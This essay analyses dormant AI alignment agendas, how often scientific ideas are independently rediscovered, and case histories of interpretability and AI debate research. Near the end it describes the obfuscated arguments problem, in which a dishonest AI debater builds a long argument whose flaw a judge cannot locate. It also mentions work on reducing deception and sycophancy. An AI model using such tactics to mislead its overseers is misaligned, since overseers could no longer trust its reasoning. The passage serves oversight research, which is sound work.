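# What rediscovery implies for the value of preserving dormant alignment agendas

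## Dormant alignment agendas and the two ways they return

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, including systems that may one day be more capable than their supervisors. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, has one heading for teaching human objectives to models and another for "scalable oversight", which covers ways of keeping a system aligned when people cannot directly evaluate its output. Proposals for scalable oversight include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

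Researchers usually sort this work into agendas. An agenda is larger than a paper, and several groups can share one, just as one person can work on several. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a series of yearly surveys, covers about 70 agendas. To identify them, its compilers looked for "similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas vary greatly in size. Arb Research, which produced the survey, counts more than 500 full-time staff working on the routine adjustment of model outputs that most AI companies carry out, and three on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned.

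A *dormant agenda* is a line of alignment research that people once pursued and have almost entirely stopped working on, though nobody has refuted it.

### Why work stops

The most obvious reason agendas go dormant is lack of money, and many have very little. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists $55,000 in publicly announced funding for QACI, a proposal for having an AI work out its own objective from a formal specification, and $60,000 for a project of about two people trying to define agency mathematically. Another entry, on formalising the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, had the equivalent of one person working half-time. These are outsiders' estimates from public information, but if they are roughly right, one rejected grant application or one researcher taking a new job could end the work.

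A team can also run short of resources inside a rich company. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The following May, Fortune (2024) reported that a lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, citing a source familiar with the team. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, complained that it had struggled to get computing time, and five sources supported his complaint.

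Teams also dissolve gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 staff who had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level ability across most tasks), about 16 remained that August. He described the departures as "just people sort of individually giving up". When a group shrinks this way, there may be no date on which its agenda ended and no natural occasion for anyone to record how far the work had got.

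Some ideas stall because the AI systems needed to test them do not exist yet. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses whether an AI would grasp the boundaries of what people want after a few examples, after millions, or never. For years, researchers could only argue about this, mostly as philosophy. Once language models were good enough, the nonprofit Redwood Research was able to test it with a dozen researchers, thousands of dollars of computing and 4,300 pieces of fan fiction.

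Other agendas go dormant because their authors lose faith in them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since long before the current AI companies existed, opened a set of new research directions in 2017. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on them and a search for more promising paths. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left to make them the main effort. MIRI (2020) described its funding as good and skipped its winter fundraiser, so money was not the problem. In its next strategy update, MIRI wrote as a general principle that if an old strategy proves wrong, "we should just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on". That is sensible advice for an organisation with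 limited staff, but it leaves open who, if anyone, keeps the discarded work usable.

Fashion is harder to document. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem by a critic of the field's direction, claims that most researchers now choose problems because they are easy rather than because they are likely bottlenecks. The essay largely assumes this and concedes that many people will disagree. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarises a related account by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which the older alignment community's concepts failed to compete with those of machine learning for recruits. Even if both diagnoses are wrong, people leave every field, so an agenda that attracts no newcomers will eventually run out of people, whatever its merits.

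A more optimistic reason for agendas to go dormant is the belief that the work is no longer needed. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, a Transformer article whose title rejects this belief, Adrià Garriga-Alonso explains that he quit his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

These causes often occur together, as they did at OpenAI, but what would make the work useful again depends on the cause. If an agenda depends on better models, people can see when those models arrive. An agenda that its researchers gave up on needs a new argument or result, and the people best placed to recognise it have moved to other work. An unfashionable agenda may already be useful without any change to the idea. Agendas that people shelved because other methods seemed sufficient are awkward because they become important when those methods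 fail, possibly at short notice.

### Refuted, renamed, or only missing a team

An agenda is refuted, rather than just abandoned, only when someone shows by proof or experiment that it cannot do what its authors hoped. Soares's statement about the 2017 directions is a judgement about where two people's effort should go, not a refutation. Few agendas get even thorough public criticism, so work on one can stop without anyone having established whether it could succeed. The 2025 review found technical critiques "somewhat rare", though it warned that its own coverage of them was probably poor. The previous year's review found none for QACI or for formal work on corrigibility (designing AI systems that accept correction and shutdown).

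Partial refutations complicate matters because a flaw in one version of a proposal may or may not affect related versions, and someone has to check. Max Harms proposed a corrigibility scheme called CAST in 2024, and the 2025 list of outputs includes Harms's post *Serious Flaws in CAST*. The same list includes a safety case by Ram Potham that uses the same idea.

Renaming makes some active agendas look dead. The 2024 compilers replaced the established term "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment" because they thought a label should be one that the people under it would endorse. They also listed the "descendents" of shard theory, which models an agent as an ensemble of competing influences, and remarked that it was now more of an empirical machine learning agenda. In 2025 they reorganised the whole taxonomy, grouping agendas less by charismatic leaders and more by type of solution. Anyone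 who compared the two lists by name alone would count many agendas as dead when they had only been renamed or regrouped.

The most common mistake is to confuse an agenda with its best-known team. Each review ends with a "Graveyard" of work that the compilers know to be inactive, and every item in the 2024 edition's list is an organisation or part of one: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, MIRI's agent foundations group, several teams and people at OpenAI, a university laboratory that had moved, and one research group's project on interactions between language models. According to the MIRI entry, some of the group's members had continued elsewhere. The 2025 edition lists agent foundations, the attempt to define notions such as agency and optimisation precisely, as an active agenda with ten recent outputs.

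OpenAI's Superalignment team is a good test of the distinction because its end was very public. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) recounts that the company announced the project on 5 July 2023, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI aimed to solve the alignment problem within four years and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. According to Quartz, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team and was folding its work into other research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024) reports that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over responsibility for research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman had also left by the end of the year.

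The 2024 Graveyard nonetheless lists only "the name" of the Superalignment team. A reader objected that the team itself had gone, and that they had seen no new work from OpenAI towards its stated goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Stag, one of the compilers, replied that another OpenAI group was doing relevant follow-up work and that the agenda was alive elsewhere in the community. The reader accepted that the agenda was alive elsewhere, and later evidence supports this. In 2025, Arb Research found neither a named successor to the team nor a public alignment agenda at OpenAI. But it listed Leike among the researchers at Anthropic, and estimated that between 2 and 20 full-time staff were working on weak-to-strong generalization, which the 2024 compilers had associated with the team. The goal of automating alignment research has also survived. *Automated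 Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes work from an Anthropic fellowship programme in which AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best proposed methods reduced those failures significantly.

So the Superalignment agenda is still active, although its team is gone. But its ambitious ideas that never got their computing time may be dormant. The people who had them have since scattered, and an outsider cannot tell whether anyone is still pursuing those ideas.

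Lists of this kind also contain mistakes. The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025, and one reader of the later edition found that three of the paper titles listed for their own group did not exist. Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts might inform AI design, appeared in the 2023 survey but was missing from the next one until he pointed out that he was still working. Absence from a survey is therefore weak evidence that an agenda is dormant. Asking the people involved is better, and the compilers did so for most of the agendas they moved off the live list in 2025.

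### Revival, rediscovery and the ground between

A dormant agenda can return in two ways. In *deliberate revival*, people who know the earlier work resume it and build on it. In *independent rediscovery*, people arrive at an earlier idea again without having drawn on the earlier work. Telling the two apart requires knowing how those people came to the idea.

In an invented example, Amara publishes a scheme in 2018 for catching dishonest models. A researcher asks the model a question directly, asks it again as a long series of smaller questions, and compares the answers. No model at the time can handle the smaller questions. Amara's grant runs out and she takes a job in insurance. A lecturer who once read her paper turns the scheme into a class exercise without naming her. Eight years later Tomas, who took the class and now works with a far stronger model, half remembers the exercise, builds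 the scheme and publishes it as new.

Tomas has never heard of Amara, so he is not reviving her work. But her idea reached him through the lecturer, who had kept it in circulation informally and without credit, so he has not rediscovered it independently either. His paper does not cite hers, and he would sincerely deny having copied anyone, so a historian working from citations and interviews would probably record an independent rediscovery. Enough such mistakes would make ideas seem to come back unaided more often than they do.

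A rediscovery can also be mistaken for a revival. Suppose that Tomas never took the class, thought of the scheme himself, and found Amara's paper only when he searched the literature before publication. He would cite her in his introduction, and his work would look like a revival of hers. In both versions, we want to know whether Tomas would have had the idea at about the same time if Amara had never published. Citations can't settle that, and Tomas may not know himself.

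### The question about preservation

*Preservation* is anything done to keep a dormant agenda usable. It takes three forms. An archive stores the agenda's papers, notes and code where later researchers can find them. Paid researchers maintain a working understanding of the agenda, including what was never written down. Benchmarks and working code let newcomers test on new AI systems whether the old idea has become practical.

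All of this costs money and attention that could go to live research, and an archive is much cheaper than a salary. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends partly on what happens to ideas that nobody preserves, including whether someone rediscovers them. In the version where Tomas never attended the class, he arrives at Amara's scheme by himself, and the field has the idea in 2026 without help from her paper. This outcome supports two conclusions with opposite policy implications. One is that preservation was unnecessary, because the idea came back anyway. The other is that preservation failed, because Tomas spent his time redoing work that had been available in a usable paper for eight years.

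## How often ideas are found again in science

Historians and sociologists of science studied independent rediscovery long before alignment research existed. They call a discovery that two or more people or teams made independently a *multiple*, and a discovery made only once a *singleton*. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. If most ideas are multiples, someone will probably rediscover a dormant agenda even if nobody preserves it, so preserving it saves some time at most.

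In 1961 the American sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that more than one person makes independently, even when only one discoverer is on record. He thought that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post that quotes the passage, also gives one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries that remained unknown after his death and that other scientists made again.

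Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. He warned that if funders tried to avoid duplication by giving only one or a few grants for a problem, they might make its solution "anything but inevitable" for some time. So even on Merton's view, a dormant agenda's return is not assured until something draws people back to the problem.

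### Famous multiples and the missing denominator

Merton collected 264 multiples. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later assembled 1,434 after a decade of manual searching, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*

Simonton explained multiples mainly by chance. Suppose that many people try for a discovery and each has a small chance of success. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events:

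P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here k is the number of people who make a given discovery, and μ is the average of k over all the discoveries within reach. If μ is 1, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, another 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the formula accounts for almost all the variation in Merton's collection and in an older one of about 150 cases by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. He estimates that over a third of possible discoveries are "nulltons", which nobody makes.

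The estimate of nulltons is the weakest part of the model, because nobody can count discoveries that no one has made. In 1986 Simonton ran six versions of the model as computer simulations. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but the number of nulltons varied. A model that fits the collected cases well can therefore still be wrong about how many ideas get lost.

Collections of famous multiple discoveries cannot give a rate of rediscovery, because they include only ideas that came back, and a rate also requires the number that could have come back. Merton acknowledged part of this difficulty when he noted that we usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it without solving it.

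*Re-inventing Willis*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, traces eight mathematical models and statistical regularities that were each rediscovered at least once. Bienaymé and Cournot described the branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out, in the 1840s, and other people rediscovered it six times over the following century. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude, half in jest, that scientists spend most of their time re-inventing things. But their table includes only ideas that were rediscovered, so it can't be used to estimate how many stayed forgotten. It is more useful for showing how long rediscovery took. For the ideas in the table, the first rediscovery came about 12 to 43 years after the original discovery.

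### Studies with a denominator

A better method is to take a whole population of ideas and count how many had more than one discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies that try this.

In the spring of 1966, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, asking whether anyone had ever "anticipated" (scooped) their work. According to Clancy, 63% said this had happened at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If these people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%. The two answers are compatible, since someone who does 40 projects at a 2.5% risk each has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. However, respondents judged for themselves whether a rival's result was the same as theirs, and anyone who had dropped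 a project after being scooped would no longer have listed it as current.

Hill and Stein had much better data. They studied structural biology from 1999 to 2017. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and normally deposit a finished model in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The deposit usually stays confidential until then. Hill and Stein could therefore see when separate teams had been working on the same or closely related proteins. They found multiple discovery for 2.9% of proteins.

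This is probably the best of the measurements because almost every finished model is in the bank, including those from teams that were not first. It still misses teams that gave up before they had a model. Structural biologists can also largely agree on what counts as the same target, which is unusual. Alignment researchers who start from different worries may never pose the same problem, so 2.9% could easily be too high for them.

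Painter and colleagues used words as a proxy for ideas. They listed the technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new terms that also appeared in a later year, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy guesses that 2–3% is a more plausible rate of independent discovery, partly because the same author sometimes wrote more than one of the papers. Two papers can also use the same new term for different purposes.

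Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013, US patent rights went to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. If two groups applied for essentially the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012. The rate is about 0.02%, even if every decision concerned independent invention by more than one group.

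That is less than a hundredth of the rate for proteins. Some of the difference probably comes from the rules of patenting and scientific publishing. An inventor who learns that a rival has already patented an idea has little reason to apply. Most scientists who are beaten to a result still publish it, and Hill and Stein estimate that they receive only about 20% fewer citations than the winner.

Even the higher academic figures are hard to reconcile with Simonton's estimate of nulltons. With μ at 1, his formula implies that about 42% of the discoveries anyone makes are multiples. Matching the 2.9% found for proteins requires a μ of about 0.06, which raises nulltons from a third to 94% of all possible discoveries. The 94% is not a reliable estimate, since some proteins attract many more teams than others. But the same formula gives such different results because Simonton's data consist of famous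 multiples, while the protein data are close to a census.

### From scoops to rediscovery

These studies measure simultaneous discovery, while the fate of a dormant agenda depends on whether someone finds its ideas later. Clancy connects the two with a thought experiment. A researcher has an idea that would take a year to develop and publish, and there is a 2–3% chance that someone else publishes it in that year. If she drops the idea and the chance stays the same in every following year, then 2–3% is its *rediscovery rate*, the chance per year that someone finds the idea again if the earlier work is not used.

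If the chance that someone rediscovers and publishes an abandoned idea is r each year, the chance that nobody does so in n years is (1 − r)^n. At 2–3% a year, the idea has a 54–67% chance (0.97^20 to 0.98^20) of staying lost for 20 years.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years | Years until the odds of rediscovery are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
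| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

Clancy thinks 54–67% is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that an idea goes 20 years without rediscovery. If a project takes two years instead of one, the same risk of being scooped is spread over a longer period, and the chance rises to 74–82%. He also questions two assumptions behind the calculation, that the rate of rediscovery stays constant and that it is the same for all ideas.

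The rate of rediscovery is unlikely to be constant. It may rise as other researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge and make the missing idea easier to see, or fall as the field moves on. Rates of scooping also come from projects that at least one person was pursuing at the time, so the problem was already attracting attention. A dormant agenda has lost that attention, which suggests a rate below 2–3%, at least at first.

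How the rate of rediscovery changes after work on an idea stops probably depends on why it stopped. If the idea couldn't be tested without better models, the rate might stay near zero for years and then jump, because everyone gets the means to test it at about the same time. An idea dropped because it was unfashionable has no similar event ahead that would cause a jump.

Direct evidence on later rediscovery is scarce because people who could repeat a discovery usually hear about it first and work on something else. Patent records provide some evidence, since examiners note which earlier patents led them to reject an application as not new. Cotropia and Schwartz examined 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had used about 14% of them to reject an application filed between 2008 and 2017.

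Many of these rejections were only partial, and applicants could often narrow their claims and try again. Roughly allowing for this, Clancy estimates that later inventors repeated at most about 8% of patents over a decade, or 0.8% a year. At that rate, an idea has an 85% chance of going 20 years without rediscovery. He hesitates to put much weight on the estimate, which leaves out inventors who searched the records, found the earlier patent and gave up, but includes people who copied a patent and failed to disguise it.

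A change in US patent rules suggests roughly how much repetition happens because inventors have no way to know about earlier work. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing. Before that, it kept them private until it granted a patent, which could take years. Lück and colleagues compared applicants from just before and just after the change. Earlier publication led to 5–15% fewer new applications that overlapped with pending ones. Most of the overlap therefore continued even though inventors could find earlier applications sooner.

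### Science behind closed borders

Wars and political divisions allow a longer test, because they can keep scientists from hearing about a discovery that they might then make themselves. The First World War split international science into two camps. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that enemy journals arrived more than a year late and that conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

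During the First World War, scientists in the two camps worked on increasingly different topics. If ideas were simply "in the air", they should have kept working on much the same things. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the titles of papers into English, reduced the words to their stems, and scored the similarity of topics statistically. They compared each title with the five closest titles from its own side and the five closest from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as close to work from Germany and its allies as to other American work. Similarity to enemy papers then declined steadily until the war ended, and the two sides did not fully converge afterwards.

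Clancy reads this as a sign that science diverges when communication stops. But titles are evidence about topics, not particular discoveries, and wartime governments may have wanted different things from their scientists. Still, scientists who work on different topics have fewer chances to make the same discoveries independently.

Borjas and Doran studied mathematicians before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. From the 1930s, Andrei Kolmogorov developed important results in probability and attracted talented students in Moscow. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved one of David Hilbert's famous problems and founded symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less work in these subfields than the size of their community would suggest.

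Borjas and Doran attribute this to the lack of an American equivalent of Kolmogorov and Arnold. Their explanation is compatible with Merton's theory of genius. Merton thought that other people would eventually repeat a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would take many of them to do what one person had done. An alignment agenda that depends on one unusually able researcher may likewise need several people to reinvent it.

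A problem had stumped Persi Diaconis of Harvard for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who he thought might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians resumed, he asked one of them. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. This is only one anecdote, from a 1990 New York Times article, but it is close to what a field would experience if it needed a lost idea, because capable people wanted the answer for two decades and did not find it.

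Some evidence points the other way. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more after the Soviet Union collapsed, but neither the total number of papers nor the citations to them changed much. If the rediscovery rate were really 2–3% and the two communities had been completely isolated, American mathematics would have lacked most Soviet ideas, and their sudden arrival would probably have had a larger effect. Clancy suggests that the most important results may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that American mathematicians may have found them independently. The first explanation favours keeping old work in circulation and the second makes it less necessary, but nobody has yet established how much each explains.

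### Crowded ideas and lonely ones

Rediscovery rates clearly differ between ideas. In a second study of proteins, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only information available before anyone started work on it, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. The most popular cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

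Other evidence also suggests that important ideas are more likely to be found more than once. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins with one discoverer. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to say that someone had anticipated them, even after he controlled for how many papers they had written. Cotropia and Schwartz found that later applicants were more likely to repeat valuable patents, as judged by citations, renewal fees and lawsuits.

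Such differences change the 20-year calculation, even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose that half of all ideas have a rediscovery rate of 5% a year and the other half have a rate of zero. If every idea had the average rate of 2.5%, 60% would still be lost after 20 years. With the mixture, 68% would still be lost, and almost three quarters of those would never be rediscovered. So if an agenda has been dormant for ten years without anyone reinventing any of it, its rate is probably low, unless the conditions for the work have recently changed.

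Li and colleagues nonetheless argue that breakthroughs are usually multiples and "remain inevitable under the right intellectual conditions". They do not search for multiples one by one. Instead, they use the disruption index, a measure of how far later researchers cite a paper in place of the work it built on:

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

Ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nj the number that cite both, and Nk the number that cite only its references. Li and colleagues show that D depends largely on competition between the paper and its most-cited reference, so they treat a high D as a sign that the paper has displaced that reference. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They counted papers as a multiple discovery if they had displaced the same reference.

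The sizes of these groups had a long tail, with more very large groups than expected under a Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues report the same pattern in Merton's collection, in Simonton's, and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank.

Displacing the same reference probably isn't enough to make two papers the same discovery. In the best examples, the papers do share a discovery. Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, using different formal systems. But different discoveries can replace the same old work. Li and colleagues compare displacement to light bulbs replacing candles. Gas lamps, a different invention, also replaced candles.

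Their main statistical check does not remove this doubt. Among papers with a high D, 62% were in the same field as their most-cited reference, against 1.5% if the pairing were random. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, and 38% of the pairs did not share one. The method also does not establish that the discoveries were independent, since whoever wrote a later paper in a group may have read the earlier ones. A figure caption in the paper even describes multiple discoveries as "not independent". Many of these groups are probably not multiples in Merton's sense.

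The long tail is more convincing than the claim of inevitability, because the protein data do not depend on the disruption index. It conflicts with Simonton's finding that a Poisson distribution fits Merton's collection well. But a few hundred cases collected by hand may fit either curve tolerably, especially if historians overlook many multiples with few discoverers, as Simonton suspected. In any case, we would expect a long tail if a few problems attract many researchers and most attract hardly any, so it gives no assurance that a randomly chosen idea has a second discoverer.

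### Important only in retrospect

For important ideas, Clancy tries a rediscovery rate of 10% a year, which leaves only a 12% chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years. The 10% is illustrative, because the studies show that important ideas attract more people but not that the rate rises by this much. He concludes that the "main trunk" of scientific knowledge is fairly secure but that its branches and twigs are not. An alignment agenda contains both, so someone could reinvent its central idea without ever recovering most of the details.

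How well importance protects an idea from being lost also depends on whether people recognise that importance in advance. In Hill and Stein's study, the proteins that attracted many researchers already looked valuable before the work began. When an idea looks minor, few people pursue it, and if one of them gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else finds it. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect.

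Work on weak-to-strong generalization continued after OpenAI's Superalignment team disbanded because people elsewhere already considered it worth pursuing. The learning-theoretic agenda, with a staff of three, has much less outside interest to protect it. It may never matter, but if it does, its small following makes it unlikely to be rediscovered in time. Anyone who wants to preserve agendas like it has to choose them while most researchers still see little reason to work on them.

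## How earlier alignment ideas came back

Alignment research has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so nobody can count how many of its ideas were discovered more than once. The evidence is a handful of cases, and the same questions apply to each: when someone first stated the idea, how long it lay dormant, what revived it, whether the later paper cites the earlier one, whether the original authors took part, and which old results the later work reused. In several apparent revivals, the idea had never really gone dormant, and the best documented reinvention is of work that nobody had set aside.

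### Interpretability: two communities, one subject

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already doing this with language models by 2016. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to check whether a network's internal activity held information such as a sentence's syntax, and looked for single neurons that responded to sentiment or grammar. This work got its first dedicated workshop in 2018 and its own track at the main computational linguistics conference in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the field.

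A second group came from computer vision. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for working out a network's algorithms from its weights. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classification and which dominated interpretability in vision at the time. The approach was new for image models. In 2021 the group, with several members now at Anthropic, turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that its goals and methods there continued what NLP researchers had been doing for years. Many people from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, joined because they thought understanding language models might reduce an existential risk.

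Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, criticized the AI safety community for being isolated in a 2023 series of blog posts, and discussed this criticism in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He said that safety researchers were sometimes too eager to start things up, rename them and rehash old work. His main example was polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, which makes its function hard to identify. Machine learning researchers had studied a very similar problem under the name "disentanglement" well before the safety community gave it a new name. Casper also discussed Softmax Linear Units, a method that reduces polysemanticity by making neurons compete to be active. The disentanglement literature already contained versions of this competition, known as lateral inhibition, along with several other remedies.

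Filan objected that the Softmax Linear Units paper refers to lateral inhibition by name, and that one of the original papers on polysemanticity discusses disentanglement. Casper conceded that the authors probably knew the earlier work. His complaint was about their readers, who follow a few laboratories, hear about one remedy and give it too much weight. He included himself among them, since nobody can read the whole machine learning literature. He also allowed that a second vocabulary can be useful. Turing machines and the lambda calculus describe the same computable functions, but computer science may have learned more from having both.

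Casper's best-known example doesn't fully support the charge. The researchers cited their predecessors, though less fully than he would have liked, but that knowledge didn't reach the paper's audience.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give a cleaner example, activation patching. A researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes, which helps identify the parts that cause a behaviour. In a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The gap was only two years, but the earlier papers were public and concerned the same kind of system. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that popular tutorials often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who followed one would have missed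 most of the older work.

NLP researchers complained about this in public. Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found the 2018 workshop, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing again. These are social media posts by people who felt ignored, and they don't measure how much work was duplicated. But they name particular methods and papers, so readers can check the claims.

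The reasons were largely social. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their findings on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The ignorance went both ways, and many NLP researchers did not know that the mechanistic community existed.

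The defenders replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025). Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree. Earlier studies had described components one at a time, while work on induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, explained how pairs of components interact. The newcomers also supported their claims about attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, with causal tests more often than their predecessors did.

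These histories are not independent. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka rely on them for the story of the two communities. Saphra also co-wrote, with Barez, Wu and many others, a large survey called *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which likewise describes related work that people treated as separate lines of research. The survey is more careful than the social media posts about what counts as reinvention. It traces sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time, directly to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. For recent work on circuits in language models, it claims only a resemblance to 1990s studies that extracted simple machines from recurrent networks, which could reflect either inheritance or a coincidence of subject.

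None of this work was dormant. The earlier papers were in print, their authors were still active, and the organisers of the NLP workshop eventually invited the other community to a panel. The problem was a *retrieval failure*, in which people who need earlier work do not find or recognise it even though it is accessible. Different names made this worse. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched publication databases, "mechanistic interpretability" alone returned work unrelated to neural networks, and adding "neural networks" excluded relevant papers whose authors did not use the label.

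This case is mostly discouraging for dormant agendas. If researchers can overlook a neighbouring field with its own workshop and hundreds of active members, keeping an old text online gives little assurance that anyone will use it. However, the two communities in this case had different conferences and motives. Forgotten alignment proposals are usually on forums that new alignment researchers already read, so these researchers may be less likely to miss them.

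### Debate, which never stopped

Debate looks like a better example of a return. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate each other, with a human judge's verdict as the reward. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, a person could supervise systems with much more knowledge, because each would have an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

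The proposal came with a mathematical analogy. A judge who can only carry out short computations and checks a single answer without help can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If two perfect players argue in front of the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE covers every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time, including perfect play in many board games. For example, a novice who cannot tell whether a move in Go is good can still count the score after two strong players finish the game.

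Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate in ordinary language, but dialogue systems in 2018 were too poor, so they used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Researchers kept working on debate while it waited for better models, though the idea could easily have gone dormant at this point. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, from 2019, modelled the conditions under which honesty wins, and mentions a separate project of the same year that used debate to train an image classifier. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human participants in 2020. Experiments followed once language models were good enough, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*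 (2024) reviews two studies that used the same set of reading questions. Debate did not help judges in the first, from 2022, but did in the second, from 2023. The 2023 team suggested that the difference came from longer debates, a bigger gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, and the judge's freedom to ask questions.

Work on debate between AI systems appeared in nearly every year from 2018 to 2025, and the people involved knew where the idea had come from. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker described a newer programme of such debates as "a fork of a longer-standing series of ideas in alignment", and credited the 2018 paper by name.

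One problem within the debate agenda went unsolved for years. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. Their example is RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that is known to be composite but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by stating that there is no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

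In a debate, a dishonest debater can make a long argument in which every step anyone checks is correct, while the opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere. An honest argument can look the same and draw the same objection, so the judge cannot tell which kind it is. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix. They said that Irving and others had raised the general difficulty several years earlier. The new finding was how readily human debaters could produce such arguments in natural language.

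In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen and others avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument in a form a person could check. This gives up much of what made debate attractive. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a person can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version another AI could check is short.

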